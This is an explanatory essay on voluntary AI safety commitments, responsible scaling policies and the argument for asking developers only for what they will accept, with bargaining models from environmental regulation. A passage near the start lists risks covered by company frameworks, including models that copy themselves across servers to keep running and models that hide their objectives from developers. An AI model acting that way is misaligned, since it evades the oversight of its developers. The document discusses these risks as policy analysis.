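# Keeping AI developers cooperative as a reason for voluntary safety commitments

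## Voluntary commitments, safety frameworks and model access

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, protect them against theft, and in some cases stop work if safeguards fall behind. Some people who pushed for these promises believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but still asked only for measures the companies would accept. Their reasoning, known as the engagement argument, is that companies that keep cooperating will give outsiders access to models and try out safety practices, which will make it easier to pass laws later. Critics answer that the companies end up writing their own rules, and that binding rules are delayed or never introduced.

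The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The risks are catastrophic ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks on targets such as critical infrastructure, and AI that speeds up its own development by doing AI research at expert level. Some policies also cover models that copy themselves across servers and earn money to keep running, models that help people manipulate the public on a large scale, and models that hide their real objectives from their developers.

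### How a conditional commitment works

Most of these promises take an if-then form. If tests reveal a dangerous capability, the developer pauses development until protections are strong enough; otherwise, development continues. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023, designed this form to suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the proposal METR published in September 2023, opens with the example of biological weapons.

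Suppose a developer fears that a future model could guide a novice through making such a weapon. The developer writes down in advance what would count as that ability, tests its models for it, and names two safeguards that any model with the ability would require. The first keeps users from getting the help, either because the model reliably refuses or because the company monitors and restricts use. The second prevents theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief could run a copy without the restrictions. The developer must not deploy the model, even to its own staff, until the first safeguard is in place. If it lacks the second, it must secure the weights as well as it can and train no further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

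OpenAI's version, which METR reproduces, defines the ability more precisely. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

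It has proved hard to tell when the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. Reviewing more than two years under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway from May 2025, including classifiers that screen users' inputs and the model's answers for weapons content. A less cautious company could have decided that the same results did not require stricter safeguards and still claimed to be following its policy.

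Under METR's proposal, a developer might still continue past its own limits in some scenarios, if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, such as campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

### Four instruments

The same if-then promise carries very different weight depending on the kind of document that contains it.

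| Instrument | Who writes the terms | Who checks compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, sometimes with outside advice | The company, and outsiders as far as it lets them | Criticism; the company may also change the policy |
| Negotiated pledge | Companies and a government | Often nobody in particular | Political embarrassment |
| Code with some legal effect | Experts or officials, after consulting companies | A regulator | Loss of an accepted way to show compliance with the law behind the code, and possibly a fine under that law |
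| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or public prosecutor | Penalties that a court or regulator can enforce |

A company's own policy on these risks is usually called a safety framework. It is a published document that links dangerous capabilities in the company's models to the safeguards the company will apply. The original kind was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which METR designed with five components. Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but has no threshold for weapons. All twelve provide for revision by the company. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight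 versions of Anthropic's RSP dated between September 2023 and May 2026. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to pursue regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

Companies negotiate some voluntary pledges with governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection for unreleased weights, and public reports on what the models can and cannot do. It does not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023) on the day of the announcement. At the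 AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* subsequently named six signers that had not done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The pledge carried no penalty for failing to publish. Companies can also draft the terms themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the industry's leaders had drafted the principles behind the White House accord of September 2026.

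The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main example of a code with some legal effect. Independent experts drafted it to accompany the EU's AI Act, and signing is voluntary. The Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. The code is also more specific than the pledges. In a passage that METR quotes, signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

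A statute binds developers whether or not they agree to it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The law lists the topics for the framework, but the company still sets the thresholds. A developer that departs from its own framework therefore now breaks the law as well as its public commitment. Turning an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty in this way is called codification.

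Executive orders, which set out much of US policy on AI, do not fit neatly into any of the four because a president addresses them to federal agencies. President Trump's order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing developers' models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

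### What outsiders need from developers

Government safety institutes and non-governmental evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test developers' frontier models. The main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither the institutes nor the evaluation organisations train frontier models, so both depend on developers for the models they test.

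Testers first need early access to the model. Pre-deployment access lets them test it before its public release, while a bad result can still delay the launch. To measure the danger, they need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens reveals little about its knowledge of them. OpenAI warned that models such as deep research, its research agent, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That warning was about versions from before the company added its protections.

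Testers also need the company's internal results and enough detail about its safeguards and security to judge whether they would hold. Each company largely decides how much of this to share. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports with few or no redactions, but only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic appoints the experts.

Staff time is easier to overlook, but someone at the company has to arrange the access and explain odd results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the June 2026 order to members of Congress, says that one possible drawback for companies that take part is more probing questions about model design, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Finally, a pledge needs a company's signature, which the company can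 withhold without legal penalty.

In 2023 AI developers could refuse nearly all safety commitments and requests for model access. Neither American nor British law gave an agency a general right to inspect a general-purpose model before release, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made in Washington in July were a stopgap before a longer effort to pass laws in Congress. At that time, neither the American nor the British AI safety institute existed. The closest thing to compulsion came in October, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Reporting results is much less demanding than handing over a model, and President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

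OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the American safety institute, examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

By 2026 governments had more ways to influence developers, and they did not always use them to help testers. The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI access to unreleased models, but had dropped that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even a willing developer may therefore be unable to give testers access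 if its home government objects.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden White House.
- September 2023: METR, then ARC Evals, publishes its RSP proposal, and Anthropic adopts the first RSP.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches the institute that later becomes AISI.
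- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign access agreements with the US safety institute.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
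- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which also requires safety frameworks.
- February 2026: Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its RSP.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing before release.
- June 2026: A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury reports.
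- August 2026: The administration finalises its testing framework but does not publish it.
- September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump, who calls it "morally binding".
- October 2026: The US drops its objection to early British testing of American models.
- November 2026: Reports emerge that staff at the US safety institute answer informally to the White House.
- December 2026: Congress has still passed no statute on the safety of frontier models.

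## The argument for asking only what developers will accept

Nobody has set out the engagement argument in full in one place. Its parts come mostly from two people who promoted RSPs in 2023. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the original proposal and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Put together, the argument has five premises:

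1. Adequate law on catastrophic AI risks is not coming soon.
2. Developers hold things that safety work needs, such as models, internal test results and staff time.
3. Developers will withhold these things from people who ask for too much.
4. Modest measures that most developers adopt reduce risk more than strict measures that most developers refuse.
5. Adopting modest measures makes stricter law more likely, or at least no less likely.

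The conclusion is that people who fear a catastrophe should, for now, ask only for what developers will accept.

The qualifier "for now" is important because both men thought voluntary action insufficient. Christiano wrote in October 2023 that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. Karnofsky wrote that month that the rules should almost certainly end up stricter than the ones companies impose on themselves. He repeated the point in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which introduces if-then commitments to policymakers.

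### What the proponents claimed

Christiano mostly promoted voluntary policies such as RSPs in settings where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. He thought a global, enforced pause on frontier development, including limits on making some computer hardware, would have reduced risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. Karnofsky also expected that good regulation might take a very long time, and by February 2026 he was disappointed by how little interest he saw in rules strong enough to keep the risk low. Both men were judging the political mood of the time, which campaigners for a pause think they can change. One critic told Karnofsky in 2023 that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strict pause.

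Karnofsky stressed the practical knowledge that developers hold. Somebody has to find out which tests and safeguards work on real models, and in 2024 he thought voluntary commitments might be the fastest way to do so. He later added that much of the work depends on safety-minded employees, whose time is limited.

It is much harder to find either man saying that developers will stop cooperating if people ask for too much. In 2026, Karnofsky feared something closer to resentment. He argued that a burdensome safeguard that adds little safety uses up the time of the employees who care most about safety, leads other staff to satisfy the wording of the rule and ignore its purpose, and makes many people dislike safety policies in general. He also expected a company with little interest in safety to drop a commitment as soon as keeping it hurt the company. That is a prediction about broken promises,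 and it does not show that a developer would refuse to work with METR or AISI because they made an ambitious request.

Karnofsky proposed instead to seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He said he did not value business goals for their own sake, and that taking this pain into account would produce more safety. He limited the advice to present conditions. He thought the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and to slow it down as much as safety required.

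Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, describes two situations in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In one, the developer shares your values but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the other, which Redwood calls "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks than you do, but you have some influence over it. The engagement argument concerns the second situation. If you can win only a few concessions, it makes sense to choose those that improve safety the most. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, considers the extreme case of a company where only about ten people are really concerned about catastrophic risk.

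Whether modest measures reduce total risk more than strict ones depends on how many developers would refuse the strict ones. Suppose that each developer contributes equally to the total risk. A share *a* of developers would adopt a strict measure, which cuts the risk from each of them by a fraction *s*. A share *b* would adopt a modest measure, which cuts the risk from each by *m*. The modest measure reduces total risk more when *m* × *b* is greater than *s* × *a*. In a hypothetical case, a strict measure halves the risk from each adopter, but only one developer in five adopts it, so the total falls by 10 per cent. A modest measure that cuts the risk by 15 per cent and that every developer adopts lowers the total by 15 per cent. But if two developers in five would accept the strict measure, it would lower the total by 20 per cent.

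The value of wide adoption also depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can turn to the least protected model, so strict safeguards at one company achieve little while an equally capable rival has none. Wide adoption is worth a lot in that case. But if the danger is that a company loses control of a system far more capable than any other, strict precautions at the leading company may be worth more than modest ones everywhere.

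People also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether small improvements help at all. Karnofsky thinks they do, but some people who are more pessimistic expect disaster unless safety measures become dramatically better than anything companies now plan. If they are right, slightly improving poor precautions barely changes the odds, however many companies take part. Someone with this view could accept that developers will refuse anything stricter and still see little point in asking for less.

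Christiano thought that very good RSPs, implemented well, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He explained in the discussion afterwards that he was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that stayed out, so his figure is not strong support for modest measures. One sceptic in the same discussion put the reduction nearer 1.25-fold, arguing that the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Both figures are guesses, and neither is an estimate of what companies would achieve voluntarily.

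Karnofsky's best example of a benefit comes from Anthropic. He believes that its models became harder to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) on weapons topics than they would have been without something like the RSP. The published target gave busy teams a shared reason to cooperate, though he remains unsure whether the result justified all the effort. The example also supports the engagement argument less well than it seems to, because the target that worked was ambitious. Karnofsky and METR had set their targets by asking what would make the risk low, and he had assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable. The same method also produced targets he later considered out of reach, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states.

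Christiano expected RSPs to make regulation easier by showing regulators what companies could already do, building up experience with the necessary procedures, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the model of aviation, where company policies grew into industry practice and governments turned some of that practice into law over several decades.

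Karnofsky reasoned in 2023 that voluntary policies would help whether political support for regulation was strong or weak. If it was strong, legislators would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If it was weak, industry standards that included conditional pauses would still be a major benefit. But voluntary policies could also weaken support for regulation by persuading legislators that companies already have the problem under control. Karnofsky saw this risk but thought it relatively small, and hoped to reduce it by saying openly that RSPs were not enough.

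By 2026 he expected less. He had found that regulation could much more easily require what developers already did than what nobody yet did. He noted that the most promising laws mostly required a company to have a policy, and came nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. If he is right about how legislators choose what to require, a developer that dislikes regulation has a reason to keep its voluntary practices modest, because they may later become legal requirements.

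### Three arguments that sound similar

Christiano did not think even very good responsible scaling policies were enough, though people often take the engagement argument to mean that modest measures are. He thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction were not being "responsible", and for that reason he had doubts about the policies' name.

A different argument is that good rules require experience. Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment proposed a rough timetable in which companies and others would spend one to two years publishing and trying out if-then commitments. Formal standards and outside audits would come next, and regulation might be possible "as soon as two or so years from now", which meant about September 2026. This reason for waiting would apply even if developers would accept any demand, because the problem is that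 nobody yet knows which rules work. It weakens as people learn. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) describes a dilemma for policymakers, since even pressure to follow voluntary standards can come too early. Someone persuaded by that concern might ask for less than developers would accept, while someone who believes we already know enough to write good laws could still fear that developers would stop cooperating.

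In October 2023, Karnofsky also hoped that the if-then form would win over a broad coalition, including people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared most about keeping the United States ahead. People worried about the risks would expect important safeguards soon, while sceptics would expect to pay for little more than some tests.

This argument is about building a coalition of voters, officials and companies, while the engagement argument is about what companies will accept. A company might fully agree that a danger is real and still refuse a safeguard that would drive away its customers.

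The coalition's members agree on the policy because they expect different test results, so they may stop agreeing when the results are unclear. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had overestimated how well such tests would inform the world, and that he now expected the ambiguity to last a long time.

### Who has something to lose

The argument is strongest for an evaluation organisation such as METR, which depends on developers for access and so has good reason to consider what they will tolerate. But access is useful only if the evaluator can report findings the developer would prefer to keep private.

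Unlike other outsiders, a government can change the law. It may want developers' help while it drafts a bill or trains its own testers, but if it asks only for what they will accept, it gives up that power. Karnofsky suggested instead that safety institutes publish non-binding guidance that went further than companies had been willing to go, so that people could compare the two.

Legislators may need public support before they can act, and good relations with developers would not provide it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier development, describes talking to a member of the European Parliament who agreed with it but said that she could not act without public support.

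Campaign groups need almost nothing from developers. PauseAI says it has spent about $600,000 since 2023 and is organised in more than 15 countries. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on extinction risk, pays popular video makers to discuss the subject, which developers cannot prevent by withholding a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of the group's paid YouTube collaborations drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million.

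Groups that seek radical change can lose credibility. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Shlegeris writes that people who work for such change often strike him as careless thinkers who are too attached to slogans. He adds that this is not in itself a strong reason to believe that moderates are right. Working closely with companies can also distort judgment, because it is hard to believe that people you know and like are doing harm.

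For years, much of the AI safety movement behaved as though cooperation with developers suited everyone in it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped supply people to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) likewise describes a movement that has historically worked mostly behind the scenes. Evaluators' needs justify some of this cooperative approach, but they don't give campaigners a reason to hold back.

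### Pressure from outside

One reply is that the movement can divide the work, with outsiders demanding a pause while insiders negotiate over tests and safeguards. The outsiders' demands may make the insiders look more reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of the civil rights movement. The effect can also be negative if the public or a movement's opponents judge moderates by the conduct of radicals.

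Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 among people who read about these tactics and 69.3 among those who read about peaceful marches and teach-ins. This difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the animal rights experiment gave a similar result.

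Radical aims on their own did much less. In the climate experiment, a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year had no significant effect on any measure of the moderate group's standing. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, so if the result carries over to AI, its campaign may do little to make moderates more popular. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers thought might favour a positive effect.

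Other studies suggest that the effect varies. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the link in its title. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) describes two experiments. In the first, which had 485 participants and concerned a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, which had 455 participants and concerned an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

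A demand can also change a debate without making any organisation more popular. In 2012 the climate group 350.org began urging universities to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Few institutions did so, and the companies' share prices barely moved. Two researchers analysed 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and described the results in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. They found that as the campaign spread, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax became more prominent in the coverage, while Naomi Klein's more extreme attack on capitalism had far less influence. By analogy, a call to pause AI might make mandatory testing sound moderate, but a demand that seems too extreme might have little effect.

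All of this concerns public opinion or the news, whereas the engagement argument is about what companies will concede. Baron, Neale and Rao come closer to that question in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016). Participants in their online experiment played two companies that track internet users and two activist groups that want stronger privacy. A cooperative group could endorse one company, protecting it from a damaging campaign by a confrontational group. The more harm the confrontational group could do, the more privacy protection the companies offered the cooperative one.

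The parallel with AI is imperfect. Cooperation protected companies in the experiment, but PauseAI is free to protest against a developer that works with METR. The threat also has to be serious enough for the company to care. The company that already had a basic privacy policy offered less than its rival but was still more likely to win the activists' endorsement. A developer with a good reputation for safety might likewise get away with conceding less to insiders.

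The effect of radical tactics on moderate campaigners is harder to predict when government is involved. *The Radical Flank Revisited* studied campaigns against new American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019, and found that radical tactics helped or hurt the moderates depending on how much discretion regulators had.

Activists already try to keep their groups distinct. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by a person linked to Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), PauseAI's American branch also said it had never worked with Stop AI. Simpson and colleagues suggest that this kind of distance could strengthen a positive effect, but that opponents could reverse the effect by persuading the public that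 the groups are really one.

The division of work also depends on what insiders say in public. Karnofsky worried in 2023 that people might mistake his silence about a pause for opposition, so he stated that the world would pause if it were up to him. Some critics wanted anyone who proposed voluntary measures and held a similar view to say so in the proposal. Otherwise, a legislator who hears only from well-connected moderates may assume that no expert wants more than they request.

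### The proponents' interests

Karnofsky began his October 2023 post by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he defended less rigid commitments in February 2026, he was an Anthropic employee and had led the work on its new RSP, which dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Christiano said in 2023 that he had been refining and advocating for the idea of RSPs.

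These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong. Both men also said things that a company might not want to hear. Karnofsky favoured a global pause in principle, and in 2026 he agreed that society could not leave safety to the companies. Such statements are some evidence of independence, though they posed little risk to Anthropic while no pause was expected.

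The conflict matters most where outsiders have to take an insider's word. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, but it is much harder to check how much a safeguard would cost Anthropic or whether its engineers could have met a security target. Karnofsky also wrote that some rivals would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity, but did not name them. If an insider overestimates any of these obstacles, even sincerely, the request will be weaker.

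Karnofsky described feeling enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a damaging pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. An outside reviewer could test that judgment, but he warned that independent reviewers might be hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to review the company.

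## How a threatened law changes what a developer will accept

The engagement argument treats what developers will accept as a limit that safety advocates have to work within. In economic models of pollution policy, the threat of a law moves that limit, because a company will promise more in a voluntary deal if it expects that refusing would lead to a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents a widely cited model of this kind. The model concerns a regulator and a polluting firm, but much of it carries over to AI developers.

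### The firm's choice

The regulator offers the firm an agreement to make some effort, such as cutting its emissions by a set amount. If the firm signs, the regulator gives up on legislation. If it refuses, the legislature may pass a law that demands more. Five symbols describe the choice:

- *a* is the effort the firm would promise.
- *C*(*a*) is what that effort would cost the firm.
- *p* is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the legislature passes the law if the firm refuses.
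- *L* is the effort the law would demand.
- *K* is what the law would cost the firm.

Signing costs the firm *C*(*a*) for certain. Refusing costs it *K* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which comes to *p* × *K* on average. The firm therefore accepts any effort for which

*C*(*a*) ≤ *p* × *K*.

The regulator, too, will only accept an effort *a* that it values at least as much as a chance *p* of getting *L*. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives such conditions for both sides. For an AI developer, *a* could stand for the amount of testing, security and safeguards it promises.

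Suppose a voluntary effort of *a* costs a firm *a* squared, and a law would require an effort of 10 at a cost of 120. (The same effort would cost 100 if voluntary, because a law leaves the firm less freedom over how to comply.) If the law has a 0.25 chance of passing, refusing to commit costs the firm 30 on average, so it will accept any voluntary effort up to the square root of 30, about 5.5. Waiting for the law yields an effort of 10 one time in four, or 2.5 on average.

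Most of the gain arises because the last few units of effort cost far more than the first few. The firm therefore prefers a moderate effort for certain to a gamble on a large one. If every unit cost 10, the firm would accept an effort of only 3.

If the chance of the law falls to 0.04, the firm loses 4.8 on average by refusing, so it will accept up to about 2.2, while waiting yields 0.4. The best available deal is now more than five times as good as waiting, compared with about twice as good before. People who think a law is hopeless therefore have the strongest reason to take a deal. But the deal has also become much worse, and they could improve it by making a law more likely. Advocates who stop pressing for legislation to keep developers friendly may weaken their own negotiating position.

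Segerson and Miceli (1997) concluded in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a firm generally agrees to more effort when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreed effort can reach the best level for society, though this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the firm would promise the full 10 once the chance of the law reached about 0.83. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary programmes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same idea to frontier AI. It warns that private oversight of developers could crowd out public regulation, but adds that a lasting threat of government intervention can make private oversight more effective.

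### Broken promises, a weaker threat and a stronger firm

The example assumes that the firm keeps its word. The last column below gives the effort if the firm keeps only half of the largest promise it would make.

| Chance of the law | Average effort from waiting | Largest promise | Effort if the firm keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
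| 0.68 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

A half-kept voluntary commitment is better than waiting for the law only if the chance of the law passing is below 0.3. Poor compliance is therefore a weaker objection to voluntary commitments when legislation is unlikely.

A firm may also agree to strict terms because it does not plan to keep them. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers agreements that no court can enforce, where the regulator's only punishment is to seek the law later. Because a later cost matters less to the firm than an immediate one, it may sign to delay the law. In this model the firm is willing to sign any agreement, however strict. If the same is true of AI developers, signing an ambitious pledge is poor evidence that a developer intends to carry it out.

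In Glachant's model, the firm can also lobby the legislature, so the law is weaker than it should be. If the firm always keeps its promises, an agreement is better than this weakened law, because the firm will do more to avoid the cost of lobbying. If the firm can break its promises, either the agreement or the law may be better. A legislature that resists lobbying would pass a stricter, better law, but the threat of that law would also give the firm more reason to honour an agreement.

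In the basic model, signing the deal reduces the chance of a law to zero. Advocates of voluntary AI commitments don't want that, since their fifth premise is that modest measures make stricter law more likely, or at least no less likely. The model gives a firm no reason to sign on those terms. If the chance of the law stayed at 0.25, the firm would make the voluntary effort and still face the same threat. If signing cut the chance to 0.10, the firm would promise an effort of up to about 4.5, and the average effort would be about 5.0 after counting the remaining chance of the law.

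A developer facing a threatened law may accept voluntary safety commitments to make the law less likely. Companies also make promises to please customers, staff and investors. Those promises need not depend on a bargain over legislation, and a company might well make them without being asked.

Fleckinger and Glachant examine a firm that acts before any negotiation starts. Its early effort leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator pushes less hard for one. Suppose the firm in the example makes an effort of 1 on its own, and the chance of the law falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Refusing a deal then costs the firm about 18.9 on average, including what it spends on its own effort if the law fails. It will therefore agree to an effort of no more than about 4.3, which is more than one unit below the most it would have promised without acting early.

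Fleckinger and Glachant find that early effort of this kind harms the public when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement. Early effort helps the public when the regulator can only legislate, because some effort remains if the bill fails. They conclude that a regulator with little bargaining power would do better under a rule forbidding it to make voluntary agreements. The finding depends on their assumption that the regulator can influence whether a law passes. If the regulator can influence only how strict the law is, early effort leaves the public neither better nor worse off.

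All the promises so far are the most the firm would accept. If the chance of the law is 0.25 and the regulator values every unit of effort equally, both sides gain from any deal between 2.5 and 5.5. The deal is 5.5 if the regulator has all the bargaining power and 2.5, the average result of waiting, if the firm does. The firm might offer a little less than 2.5, because a deal saves the regulator the work of getting a law passed. If the firm promises 2.5 and delivers half of it, the regulator gets 1.25, which is half as good as waiting.

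When several firms negotiate together, the least willing one may decide the terms. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, calls this the "toughest firm principle". By analogy, a joint pledge by AI developers might be only as strict as the developer most opposed to controls would accept.

The White House accord of September 2026 looks like a deal on the companies' terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised those terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies still faced some threat of a law, because the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They may have had the stronger bargaining position, or they may have thought a strict law unlikely, and the model predicts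 weak terms in either case.

### Gradual and threshold risk

The comparison changes if effort below some threshold does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose the threshold is 9. With a 0.25 chance of the law, the firm will promise at most 5.5, so the voluntary deal achieves nothing. Waiting gives a 0.25 chance of a law that requires 10, which is enough. Waiting is still better when the chance of the law is only 0.04, because the deal would still achieve nothing.

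In this case no deal suits both sides. Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both, but such results depend on how benefits increase with effort. Fleckinger and Glachant reach the same conclusion, but they assume that benefits rise smoothly and that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, which isn't true when there is a threshold.

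This explains much of the disagreement over the engagement argument. Someone who thinks that risk falls gradually compares 5.5 with 2.5 and takes the deal, while someone who thinks that it falls only past a high threshold compares no chance of safety with one chance in four and rejects it. The two could still agree about how developers behave and how likely a law is. Someone who believes in a threshold can also accept some deals. Once the chance of a law reaches about 68 per cent, the firm will promise 9, and if it keeps that promise, the result is better than a 68 per cent chance of a law.

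Nobody knows where a threshold would lie. If the law would be strict enough to meet it, the deal is the better choice whenever the chance that 5.5 is enough exceeds the chance of the law. If the law has a one-in-four chance of passing, someone who thinks 5.5 has a 40 per cent chance of being enough should take the deal, while someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should wait. Someone who believes in a threshold but has no idea where it lies may therefore agree with the gradualists.

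Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he does not think of the situation as a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve on which the chance of avoiding disaster jumps near a threshold. He expects small improvements to help, and his preference for achievable measures follows from that.

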